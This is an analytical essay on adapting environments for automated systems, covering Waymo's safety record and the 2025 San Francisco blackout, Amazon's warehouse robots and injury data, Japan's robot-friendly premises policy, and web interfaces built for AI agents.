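By September 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in 14 American cities, the newest being Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that the company had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and smaller numbers elsewhere (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In late October Waymo expanded its service in five areas by a total of almost 250 square miles within a week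 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

California publishes the best figures on use. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, which is about 50% more than a year earlier. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove that quarter. Robotaxis are an ordinary service in these places, though it is not yet common to own a driverless car.

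Waymo opened its driverless service to the public on the streets of Phoenix in 2020. San Antonio's airport joined the service in October 2026, on the same day that it opened to everyone in the city, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Floridi's contrast might suggest that airports would come first, but they did not. An airport has few surprises, which makes it easy to envelop, but it can still be slow to open because its authority has to issue permits.

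Comparing the cars' safety with that of human drivers is difficult because their crashes are reported differently. Since 2021, US federal rules have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 these included even the lightest contact. Human drivers often don't report crashes, including some that injure people. Teoh and colleagues, from a road safety research institute funded by American insurers, read the companies' descriptions of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. Each judgment needed the agreement of two of the three researchers. After removing duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, they had 736 crashes, and judged that 22% of them might have been reported to the police.

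Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives the results by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

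Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving, 271.3 million miles in five areas up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The analysis found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population, and 90% fewer than for people in the newest cars with modern driver aids. The last comparison is useful because it removes much of the advantage of having a new car.

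The size of the gap depends heavily on which human drivers the cars are compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, and make no such adjustments. Waymo's method seems to me a fairer match for the streets, but it relies on more modelling by a company with an interest in the answer. Both comparisons show the cars injuring fewer people in San Francisco, by about 90% in Waymo's and 76% in Teoh and colleagues'.

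None of this makes a robotaxi safe everywhere. Fatal crashes are too rare for 50 million miles of driving to support firm conclusions about them. Federal investigators opened a case in 2026 after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The record also covers only one company. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, closed its programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Other companies publish too little about their mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates.

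Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where it would have expected 93 from human drivers. No city taught pedestrians to behave differently around the cars. People on foot in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco behave much as they did in 2018, and in California they may now legally cross in more places. Ng's request that pedestrians adapt turned out to be largely unnecessary, at least on the streets where these cars drive.

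### Roads altered for automated vehicles

Some governments are also adapting roads for automated vehicles. In March 2025 Japan began trials of a priority lane for automated trucks on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, which runs between Tokyo and Nagoya. The lane operated on weekday nights from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Roadside equipment sent the trucks information about vehicles about to merge and about obstacles beyond the range of their own sensors. The trucks therefore received some of the information they needed to handle merging, a hard part of motorway driving.

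China has tried this on the scale of cities. In July 2024 five government departments named 20 cities and groups of cities to pilot what they call vehicle-road-cloud integration. A shared computing platform combines data from cameras and radar at junctions with the state of the traffic lights, and sends it to vehicles. A car equipped for the system can learn of a cyclist hidden behind a bus, whom its own sensors could not detect.

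These projects are much closer to what Floridi described than a robotaxi in Phoenix is. Unlike a map, they need equipment that somebody has to install and repair at every junction, and a vehicle that depends on it loses an ability when it leaves the equipped streets. But a public network can serve every manufacturer, while Waymo's map serves only Waymo. A city's sensors may also help people in ordinary cars, for example by improving the timing of traffic lights.

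For pedestrians, the important difference is whether they lose space. A night-time lane on a motorway takes nothing from them, since they were never allowed there, and the authorities can return the lane to other traffic by changing a sign. If an authority fenced off a lane of a city street or removed crossings to make life easier for automated vehicles, it would be restricting pedestrians as cities did in the 1920s to make way for cars. Neither the Japanese lane nor the Chinese roadside sensors require such changes.

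### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city and mobile phone networks failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and at junctions, and some stayed there.

In a later filing explaining the problem to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than the assistants could handle them. Cars that would normally have waited only a moment stayed stopped, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

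Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were in ordinary traffic jams and had nothing to do with dark signals. Waymo adds in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published a few days after the power cut, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

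The city's experience was worse than those percentages suggest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops, not cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

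Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete. The cars crossed dark junctions thousands of times, but they relied partly on the operation around them, which had a weakness that human drivers do not share. A human driver who hesitates at a dark junction has no effect on drivers across town, whereas the robotaxis all depended on the same pool of assistants, so a local difficulty became a shortage for the whole fleet. According to commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, and it is hard to untangle them if the company treats each car as independent.

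Waymo changed the data again to address the problem. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send confirmation requests less often, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. City officials wanted a remedy that depended less on the company's judgement. They told Waymo that they expected it to obey electronic boundaries around emergency scenes, which a California law provides for, and that moving disabled cars was not a job for firefighters. Such a boundary is also an envelope, but officials draw it to keep the cars out of people's way.

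### How much was the car, and how much the surroundings?

Human drivers in Phoenix use the same lanes, signals and crossings as the robotaxis. This century-old envelope therefore cannot by itself explain why the robotaxis crash less, although both would do worse without it. Waymo also chooses which streets its cars use, maps them and has remote staff.

Slow roads produce milder crashes, and nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, against 8% of the human ones. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The record includes no driving in snow, because none of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much of it. Denver gets a lot of snow, so it will be a better test.

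The types of crash give a rough idea of how much is left for the car to explain. These are the rates that Teoh and colleagues found, per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs into the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Vehicle behind runs into it | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| No other vehicle involved | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
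| Side-on or at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |

In the first two rows, the crashes that the car itself could most easily prevent fell by 91%, and those that depended mainly on the driver behind fell by 40%. If easy streets were the whole explanation, we would expect similar falls, because the same streets produce both kinds of crash. The comparison is crude, because Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front only twice, the 40% could be due to chance, and a cautious car may lead to some of the bumps from behind. But Waymo's larger dataset shows a similar pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier research over 56.7 million miles that also found the largest reduction at junctions. A machine that never drinks, texts or runs a red light would produce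 this pattern.

Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, probably more because of the vehicles than their surroundings. The surroundings do more to explain why the vehicles operate there at all, because Waymo offers driverless rides only where it has a map and staff to call on. Floridi was right that success would begin in selected and prepared places, but he overestimated how much of the preparation would have to be physical. This gives a good deal of support to the generality objection, that capable machines can use environments made for people.

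His driverless school bus is not yet in service. The village would need a vehicle that can handle snow and work without a signal, or somebody willing to pay for masts, maps and assistants for a few dozen passengers. The service would also have to be legal. As of January 2026, California did not let children ride in driverless vehicles without an adult, and Waymo was asking the state to lift the ban.

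## Warehouses, offices and packed meals arranged for robots

A company can rearrange its own building around its machines without asking the public, whereas a road authority has to consider everyone who uses the road. Amazon has done so in its warehouses, where it had more than a million robots by October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Japan's government wants offices, shops and food factories to adapt their spaces for robots too. It has also suggested changing the work so that a cheap robot can do it.

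### The floor of an Amazon warehouse

In an ordinary warehouse, workers walk to fixed shelves to collect goods. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D’Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes how much work it took to send a customer two books this way. Two people in different zones collected batches of books for many customers at once, a third separated the batches on a sorting machine, and a fourth put the right two books in a box. Wurman, D’Andrea and Mountz all worked for Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva's system instead moved the shelves to workers who stayed in one place.

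Kiva replaced fixed shelving with "pods", shelving units three feet square that stand on a grid in the middle of the floor. A squat robot can drive underneath a pod and lift it. Work stations line the edge of the grid. An order goes through these steps:

1. Central software gives the order to a station, preferably one whose other orders need the same products.
2. The software chooses a pod that holds the product and a robot to fetch it. It prefers pods that are close by and that hold several of the items the station needs.
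3. The robot works out a route across the grid, lifts the pod and joins a short queue at the station.
4. The robot turns the pod so that the right side faces the worker. A light or laser pointer marks the bin, and the worker takes out the item, scans it and puts it in the box.
5. The robot carries the pod to any free space. Pods with popular products stay near the stations, and slow sellers go to the back.

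The robots find their way by reading markers on the floor. According to Amazon, its current model, Hercules, reads a grid of them with one camera and uses another to tell people, pods and other robots apart. Wurman and colleagues contrast their warehouse robots with those used in planetary exploration and search and rescue, which face unknown surroundings. Theirs work in "a controlled, known environment", which greatly simplified the design and made it practical. These engineers made Floridi's argument about enveloping three years before his first editorial on the subject.

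Amazon keeps Hercules and a stronger robot, Titan, in areas that only authorised specialists can enter. The Engineer describes caged areas the size of football pitches, where staff once had to plot their route on a tablet before going in. Specialists now wear a vest with a radio transmitter, which makes nearby robots stop and others slow down or go round the wearer.

Warehouse workers go onto the robots' floor for much the same reason as workers enter a fenced robot cell, because something has jammed or fallen. One of them, who retrieves dropped toys and clears traffic jams, told Fortune (2019) that it was "a little nerve-racking at first" to hear robots she couldn't see. Another, quoted in WarehouseAutomation.ca's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter*, says his job is to keep the floor clear so that the robots never stop, and that without the robots he wouldn't have the job. The robots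 can cross the floor without much skill because people like him keep it in the condition the software is designed for.

This envelope is unusually easy to change. It has no conveyor belts to bolt down, and Wurman and colleagues say Kiva could open a warehouse with 50 stations in weeks and had set up small systems in a day. When an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto one customer's floor, staff closed off the area in the software and the robots went round it.

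### The jobs left for people

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, describes three common jobs. Stowers move goods from totes into the pods, pickers take them out when someone orders them, and packers put them in boxes or envelopes. All three jobs depend on hands. Finding a tube of toothpaste in a crowded bin and pulling it out is difficult in Floridi's sense, because it takes skill, and rearranging the floor doesn't make it much easier.

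Amazon is working on arms that can do it. Its newest, Vulcan, has force sensors that detect contact with an object. BTW Media reports a trial in which Vulcan succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to take an item out, but it did not attempt many of the items assigned to it, so it retrieved only 71.5% of them. Amazon started using Vulcan in Spokane and Hamburg in 2025 and expects to expand it in 2027, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's news site in October 2025, presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, but Amazon had stopped using it by the following February, according to an update to the same page.

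Some newer robots need less of an envelope. Amazon's Proteus uses sensors to avoid obstacles and moves carts among staff, without a closed floor. This supports the generality objection, but BTW Media reports that most of Amazon's fleet still moves shelves and packages inside structured facilities. We would expect this if the choice depends on cost, since Amazon has already paid for the markers and closed floors.

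The remaining workers are expensive compared with the robots, so the system is designed to avoid making people wait. Wurman and colleagues say their main aim was to keep workers at the stations "as busy as possible" with the least hardware, space and stock. A small queue of pods brings a new shelf face every six seconds, which allows 600 picks an hour. They estimate that a warehouse shipping 100,000 boxes a day could operate with 25 people at a time instead of 75.

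Before robots, a picker at Amazon's most common type of warehouse had to find and scan about 100 items an hour. With robots, the target rose to as many as 400, according to Reveal's *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation based on leaked company records. Cecilia Hoyos, a worker in Washington state, told Reveal that the robots seemed "so cool" when they arrived, but that she soon wished she were walking again. Standing for ten hours and repeating the same movements was harder on her body, since walking rests the arms, and she no longer met colleagues on her way round the building.

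### Injuries at robotic and conventional sites

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, tested whether robots make this work safer. They used yearly injury records from 2016 to 2020 for 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, the warehouses that store goods and pack orders. They called an injury severe if the worker missed days of work and non-severe otherwise. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries.

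*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), from Greenwood's university, George Mason, explains the difference. Severe injuries include broken bones and bad falls, and robots do much of the heavy lifting and long-distance walking that cause them. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and other repetitive-motion injuries. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites often called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older sites. But some reported targets two to three times higher, and some described burnout or "zoning out".

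Injuries during busy periods such as Black Friday and Prime Day also support the idea that the pace of work is partly to blame. In those periods, strains and sprains rose more, relative to cuts, fractures and bruises, at robotic sites than at conventional ones. If robotic sites merely recorded injuries more carefully, we would expect cuts and bruises to rise as well.

Whether a robotic site has more injuries in total depends on the mix of severe and non-severe injuries it would have had without robots. If a site had 4 severe and 4 non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers without robots, applying the two percentages would give 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. The total rises whenever a site starts with more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

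Reveal's findings seem to contradict the study. Reveal examined weekly records from 2016 to 2019 for more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Among sites handling small and medium-sized goods, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at those with robots. According to the blog OnLabor, the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, found a gap of 54% for 2019, with 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites.

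Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "serious" injury. Reveal and the unions count any injury that leads to time off or restricted duties. If a picker strains a shoulder and spends a month on light duties, Reveal counts the injury as serious, while Burtch and colleagues class it as non-severe. Under the broader definition, the typical Amazon worker with a serious injury is away from their regular job for almost nine weeks, according to a document published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats.

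Amazon chose which sites would have robots, so these comparisons are not experiments, and the robotic sites may differ from the others in age, size or management. Reveal dealt with one such problem by comparing only sites that handle similar goods. Amazon has argued that its injury rates look high because it records injuries more thoroughly than its competitors do. That could explain a gap between Amazon and other companies, but not a gap between Amazon's own warehouses, unless injuries are also recorded more thoroughly at the robotic ones.

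These injuries are avoidable even in warehouses that use robots. In 2015 OSHA inspected a robotic warehouse in New Jersey and recommended measures such as an extra rest break and rotating workers between jobs during the day. Amazon later tried job rotation, and its safety staff recorded fewer injuries. But Reveal found that half of the trial sites suspended the rotation during Prime Week in 2019, when the work was busiest. In another trial, Amazon blocked off the highest and lowest shelves so workers wouldn't have to stretch or stoop, but five of the six sites paused the trial before Prime Day.

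### Amazon's dispute with the Senate committee

The Senate HELP Committee's staff spent 18 months investigating Amazon and interviewed 135 workers. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, against an industry average of 4.8. Amazon's rate was almost twice that of all other warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023. These figures compare Amazon with other companies, not robotic sites with conventional ones, so we can't use them to separate the effect of robots from that of Amazon's management.

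The report is more useful on pace. During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining people for working too slowly and gave them more time off. In 2020 the team on an internal project called Soteria found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior managers refused because they worried about productivity and on-time delivery. In 2021 the team on another project, Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury increased. The committee says that Amazon decided not to enforce that limit.

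Amazon replied that the report was selective and out of date. It says that its own economists found Soteria's methods flawed, and that the forced breaks tested in Elderwand did not work. It also points to a case in Washington state, where a judge threw out safety citations against the company after six weeks of testimony, ruling that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal.

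The ruling counts against the committee, but failing to prove that a pace is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. Both accounts of Elderwand may be true. The committee also says that short breaks had no effect on these injuries, but it faults Amazon for never imposing the limit on repetitions, and a failed trial of breaks doesn't show whether a limit would work. The committee relied heavily on workers who came forward, which weakens its evidence, though this was partly because Amazon gave it only 285 documents and no internal emails.

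Amazon mainly argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as deliveries got faster. Instead, from 2019 to 2023, its rate of recorded injuries fell by 28% and its rate of injuries causing lost workdays fell by 75%. But deliveries can get faster without anyone picking faster, and Amazon itself attributes its faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers. Starting from 2019 also makes the decline look larger, since that year's rate was 24% higher than the rate in 2017.

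The 75% figure leaves out people on light duties. An analysis by NELP, a workers' rights organisation, put Amazon's rate of light-duty injuries at 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 for the rest of the industry (The Nation, 2024). Burtch and colleagues found this kind of injury more often at robotic sites, so a measure that counts only lost workdays would make robots look safer than they are.

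More recent figures do not settle the dispute. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) reports that Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, but that the 2024 rate was still more than 80% above the target. InternetUA, citing the BBC, reports that Amazon's latest worldwide figures show a 43% fall in recorded injuries since 2019 and a 70% fall in injuries that cause people to miss work. By these figures, the company's injury rate fell while its robot fleet grew about fivefold, from about 200,000 wheeled robots in 2019. Adding robots therefore does not inevitably mean more injuries, at least across the company as a whole.

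The robots made a much faster pace possible, and Amazon decided how fast people had to work. The company gained productivity, and customers got cheaper, quicker deliveries. Workers were spared a lot of walking and some bad accidents, but they had more strains, and few had any say in the targets. Amazon could slow the work down without rearranging the warehouse. It has also made some changes to reduce the physical strain on workers. Its software now directs goods towards shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and Vulcan takes items from the top and bottom rows. Stations can be designed to suit workers as well as robots, but workers will benefit less if their targets rise at the same time.

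### Japan's robot-friendly environment

Few companies have Amazon's money, or enough identical buildings to justify designing their own robots. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has tried to give smaller users some of Amazon's advantage by getting them to change their premises in the same way. Yohei Itabashi, an official in the ministry's robot policy office, explains the policy, which began in 2019, in *「ロボットフレンドリーな環境」の実現* ("Realising a robot-friendly environment", 2024). He argues that companies should change their workflows and buildings so that robots can work there easily, rather than take the setting as given and fit robots into it afterwards.

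The ministry's reasons are that Japan is short of workers in every industry and that robots are too expensive for most of the places that need them. Itabashi attributes the high prices to a practice that worked well in Japanese factories, in which a specialist firm carefully adapts each robot to its site. The result is a one-off with features the next customer doesn't need half of, so the market stays small and prices stay high.

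Suppose, using invented figures, that designing a robot system costs 60 million yen and building each copy costs 10 million. A company that orders its own system pays 70 million, but if twenty companies arrange their premises to suit the same design, each pays 13 million. The saving depends on all twenty agreeing, which is why METI set up committees of robot makers and robot users. According to The Property Report's *Japanese firms coordinate to help workplaces easily accommodate robots*, about two dozen large companies were involved, and the retailers Aeon and Seven & i were expected to join.

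Itabashi gives three precedents. Cars in Japan once shared the roads with pedestrians, horse carts and rickshaws, and separating them helped cars to spread. Builders adopted standard sizes for housing materials, which made mass production easier. Shops now sell furniture designed for robot vacuum cleaners, as Floridi imagined for the Roomba. Itabashi describes the change to the roads only as a success, but a similar change in American cities left pedestrians worse off.

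The policy covers four fields: building management, shops, warehouses and food manufacturing. In offices and hotels, a cleaning or delivery robot that can't leave its floor rarely earns back its cost. The committee for buildings therefore published the first version of a standard for how robots and lifts communicate in 2021. This lets a robot call a lift and choose a floor without pressing buttons. An industry body, the Robot Friendly Asset Promotion Association, took over the work in 2022 and added a similar standard for security doors. It has also been working on a scale for how easily robots can travel through a building, and on ways for different companies' robots to share narrow spaces.

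Shops have a different problem, because they sell a huge number of products and keep changing them. METI wants retailers to build a shared database with photographs of each product, packaging details, a 3D model, its centre of gravity and the recommended way to grip it. A robot could then look up how to pick up a bottle of soy sauce instead of working it out. The plans for warehouses include standard communication between robots and other equipment, and standard case shapes that robots can handle without crushing the cardboard.

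These changes affect people in different ways. A database takes up no space in the shop, and customers don't need to know it exists. A standard case might suit a robot's gripper but be awkward for a person to carry, although its designers could easily test for that. Building owners pay for the lift connection, and tenants can still use the lift buttons.

### Packed meals

The boldest of these plans concerns prepared food in Japan, where shops sell many *bento* (boxed meals with several foods in separate portions) and side dishes such as salads. Factory workers still pack most of this food by hand, and the factories are very short of staff.

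Itabashi gives several reasons why robots haven't taken over. Boiled spinach and potato salad are soft and have no fixed shape, so a gripper can't handle them like bottles. The factories also make many different products in changing quantities and often have to switch between them. The retailers who order the meals specify how the food must look in the container. A general-purpose machine that could cope with all these variables at once would cost too much.

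A factory could build a machine for one meal, but that machine might be useless for another retailer's version, because each retailer has its own container and its own requirements for how the food should look. This leaves neither the factory nor the robot maker with a reason to invest. Even a well-designed robot hand would not solve this, because the business is divided into too many small jobs.

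METI's food committee is therefore trying to change three things together:

- **The look of the meal.** The committee is working with several retailers to relax their demands and agree on what counts as acceptable when a robot has filled the container.
- **The robot.** It is drawing up a specification for a cheap arm with only the functions the job needs.
- **The container.** It wants to standardise particular parts of the container so that a robot can fill it more easily.

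Suppose a retailer now wants a neat mound of potato salad in one corner, with a slice of cucumber leaning against it at a set angle. A robot that can drop the right weight of salad into the right compartment fails that test. If the retailer accepts a flatter mound with the cucumber lying on top, the same robot passes. The retailer has changed what counts as success, while the robot has gained no new skill and the factory may look the same as before.

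This goes further than Floridi's dishwasher example, in which the owner still expects clean plates. METI is asking retailers to accept a different result because a machine can produce it. Such a change is harder to notice than a fence or a marked floor, and people may eventually forget that they used to expect something different.

The change seems fairly harmless in this case. The salad tastes the same and feeds people just as well, and shoppers can see it before they buy it. Some of the old precision may have mattered more for competition between retailers than for the people eating the salad. The jobs that are hardest to staff are tiring and repetitive, and a cheaper way to fill the containers could keep factories open and prices down.

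If all the big retailers adopt the same relaxed standard, shoppers who prefer a carefully arranged lunch may have trouble finding one. Retailers could avoid this by keeping some hand-arranged meals, presumably at a higher price. A relaxed standard would also let human workers fill containers faster, so not all of the saving would be due to the robot. Before buying one, a factory should find out how much it would gain from the simpler meal alone. Relaxing a standard to suit a robot would be much less acceptable if the result mattered more, for example if a hospital relaxed its requirements for patients' meals because a robot couldn't keep the ingredients separate.

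Itabashi wants the whole public to show this kind of flexibility. He observes that people tend to demand perfection from machines, and that pursuing it takes so much time and money that useful robots never reach the workplace. He asks people to accept imperfect robots for now, because experience on site will improve them. His request is more open than the ones pedestrians faced a century ago, since he explains what he wants people to put up with and why. It is also reasonable when the flaw is a badly placed slice of cucumber. But it relies on a promise that the robots will improve, and his plan doesn't require retailers to raise their standards again once the robots do.

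When Itabashi wrote in March 2024, lifts and security doors had published standards, but people working on food were still deciding what to standardise. The ministry has since worked on robots that travel between buildings. METI's *Future Perspectives on Autonomous Delivery Robots Compiled* (2025) explains that small, slow delivery robots have been legal on public roads since April 2023. It proposes faster ones that could travel along the left side of the road at up to 20 kilometres an hour, and sets aside three years for intensive trials. The ministry again says that success depends on public acceptance, starting with greater awareness, though people who share a street with the robots may also want a say in where they go. In June 2025, according to METI's *Robot Industry*, the ministry set up a network to bring robots to regions that are short of workers. These are plans and trials, so they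 don't yet show whether robot-friendly premises bring prices down as Itabashi expects.

### Robots and disabled people in the same building

A wheeled delivery robot, like a wheelchair, cannot climb steps and needs wide doorways and lifts that stop at every floor. An owner who removes a raised threshold so that a robot can deliver coffee also lets wheelchair users reach the meeting room, and helps people with pushchairs, suitcases or sore knees. A landlord who has put off building a ramp for years might build one if it lets a cleaning robot in and so reduces nightly cleaning costs.

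Floors arranged for robots can also help disabled people, but most other changes made for robots don't help them without further work. A robot calls a lift by sending it a message, which does nothing for a person who can't reach the button. The owner could let people use the same connection from a phone, so that someone with limited use of their hands could call the lift and open the security door. This would be a cheap addition to a system the owner is already paying for, but somebody has to ask for it. Similarly, a robot uses a database of grip directions to work out where to hold a jar. A shop could reuse the database's photographs and packaging details to help blind customers identify the jar, but only if it builds a service for them.

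The needs of robots and disabled people sometimes conflict. Blind people in Japan rely on raised paving to find their way, but the bumps could hinder a robot with small wheels. A robot waiting in a corridor may leave enough room for someone on foot but not for a wheelchair, and a lift carrying two cleaning robots may have no space for a wheelchair. A building that scores well on a scale of how easily robots can travel through it could therefore still be bad for disabled people. The simplest safeguard is to test the route with disabled people as well as robots, and to give people priority in the lift.

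The benefit to wheelchair users may also not last, because it depends on the robots being unable to climb stairs. Some robots already can, and if they become cheap enough for offices, the landlord will no longer need the ramp for deliveries. Existing ramps would probably stay, but new ones would again depend on building law and on the needs of the people who use them.

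## Websites rebuilt for AI agents

In 2025 Floridi and several colleagues applied the idea of enveloping to the web and argued that website owners should adapt their sites to AI agents. These are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. An owner can add a separate way in for agents without changing the pages people use, whereas widening a doorway for a robot widens it for everybody. The web is a good place to test enveloping, because researchers can give the same model two versions of the same environment and compare the results.

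### Why a page made for people is awkward for an agent

A browser turns a page's code into a picture, and a person glances at the picture and ignores most of it. An agent can work from the picture or the code, but Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that each has a drawback. A screenshot leaves out whatever is not on display, such as the options in a closed drop-down menu. The code includes those options, but also a lot that matters only for drawing the page.

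Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, and developers pay for each one. Lù and colleagues estimate that the full code of a page can exceed a million tokens, so a task of 20 steps could cost about $40 at 2025 prices. That is an extreme case, and many agents instead read the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the buttons, links and text on a page. Browsers also provide this outline to the screen readers that blind people use.

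Even with the outline, an agent can fail because of a page's layout. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that was asked to count the changes one programmer had made to a software project. It logged in, found the project, opened the list of changes and started scrolling. Other people's changes filled the top of the list, and after 15 steps the agent ran out of moves and answered that the programmer had made no changes. A second agent, which could request the list directly as data, got the right answer with three lines of code.

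Redesigns also cause trouble for agents that read a page's code. A developer can rewrite that code without changing how the page looks, and the agent then faces an unfamiliar page.

### What a site can add

The smallest change is to add structured data, which means labels in the page's code that identify each item. Where a person sees "from $89" next to a picture of an aeroplane, the label specifies that 89 is a price in US dollars for one seat.

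An llms.txt file is a short guide to a website, written for language models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed it in 2024. It lists and describes the site's important pages so that a model doesn't have to work through all the code. It can't keep visitors out. Owners use an older file, robots.txt, to list the automated visitors they don't want, though a visitor can ignore it.

A program using an application programming interface (API) sends a request in a fixed format and receives data instead of a web page. Companies designed APIs for human programmers, who read each API's instructions and write code to use it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent use a site's functions without code written specifically for that site. The site publishes a list of functions in a standard format, with the inputs each one needs, and the agent chooses one.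 NLWeb, which builds on MCP, adds a function that accepts a question in ordinary language and returns the answer as labelled data.

To buy things, an agent also needs proof that it may spend the user's money. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's instructions in a digitally signed "mandate". The same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

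Lù and colleagues doubt that ordinary APIs are enough. An API usually offers fewer actions than the web page does, and many sites refuse frequent requests. An agent with a powerful access key might also bypass safeguards such as password prompts. The researchers propose a new kind of interface that would let an agent do more than the API allows but less than a person can, and would let the person pause and redirect the agent. They offer six principles for designing one, including safety and low running costs, but deliberately do not present a prototype.

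### Booking a flight both ways

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight from Montreal to Boston on a Friday morning for under $300. On an imaginary airline's ordinary site, the job might go like this:

1. The agent loads the home page, closes a cookie notice and finds the search form among the menus and special offers.
2. It types the two cities, opens a calendar and clicks forward to the right month.
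3. It reads the list of flights. The baggage rules are behind a link, so it opens each fare to compare them.
4. It declines a reserved seat, travel insurance and a hire car, each on a separate page.
5. It enters the passenger's name and card number. If the site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, or the bank texts a code to the user, the agent may have to stop and ask for help.

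If the airline has built an interface for agents, the same booking is shorter:

1. The agent connects to the airline's MCP server and receives a list of functions, such as "search" and "book".
2. It sends the airports, the date and the maximum price, and receives a record of each flight with the price and baggage allowance in labelled fields.
3. It shows the user the best match, and the user approves the flight and the amount.
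4. It sends the booking with proof of that approval. The airline checks that the agent may use the card, and the bank checks that it may start the payment.

The second route can go wrong in fewer places, and the user's consent is an explicit step. But a person browsing the first site might have noticed a cheaper flight on Thursday evening, which the agent had no reason to mention. The airline also loses a chance to sell insurance. A company that makes much of its money from extras or advertising therefore has a reason not to build the second route.

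### Agentic AI optimisation

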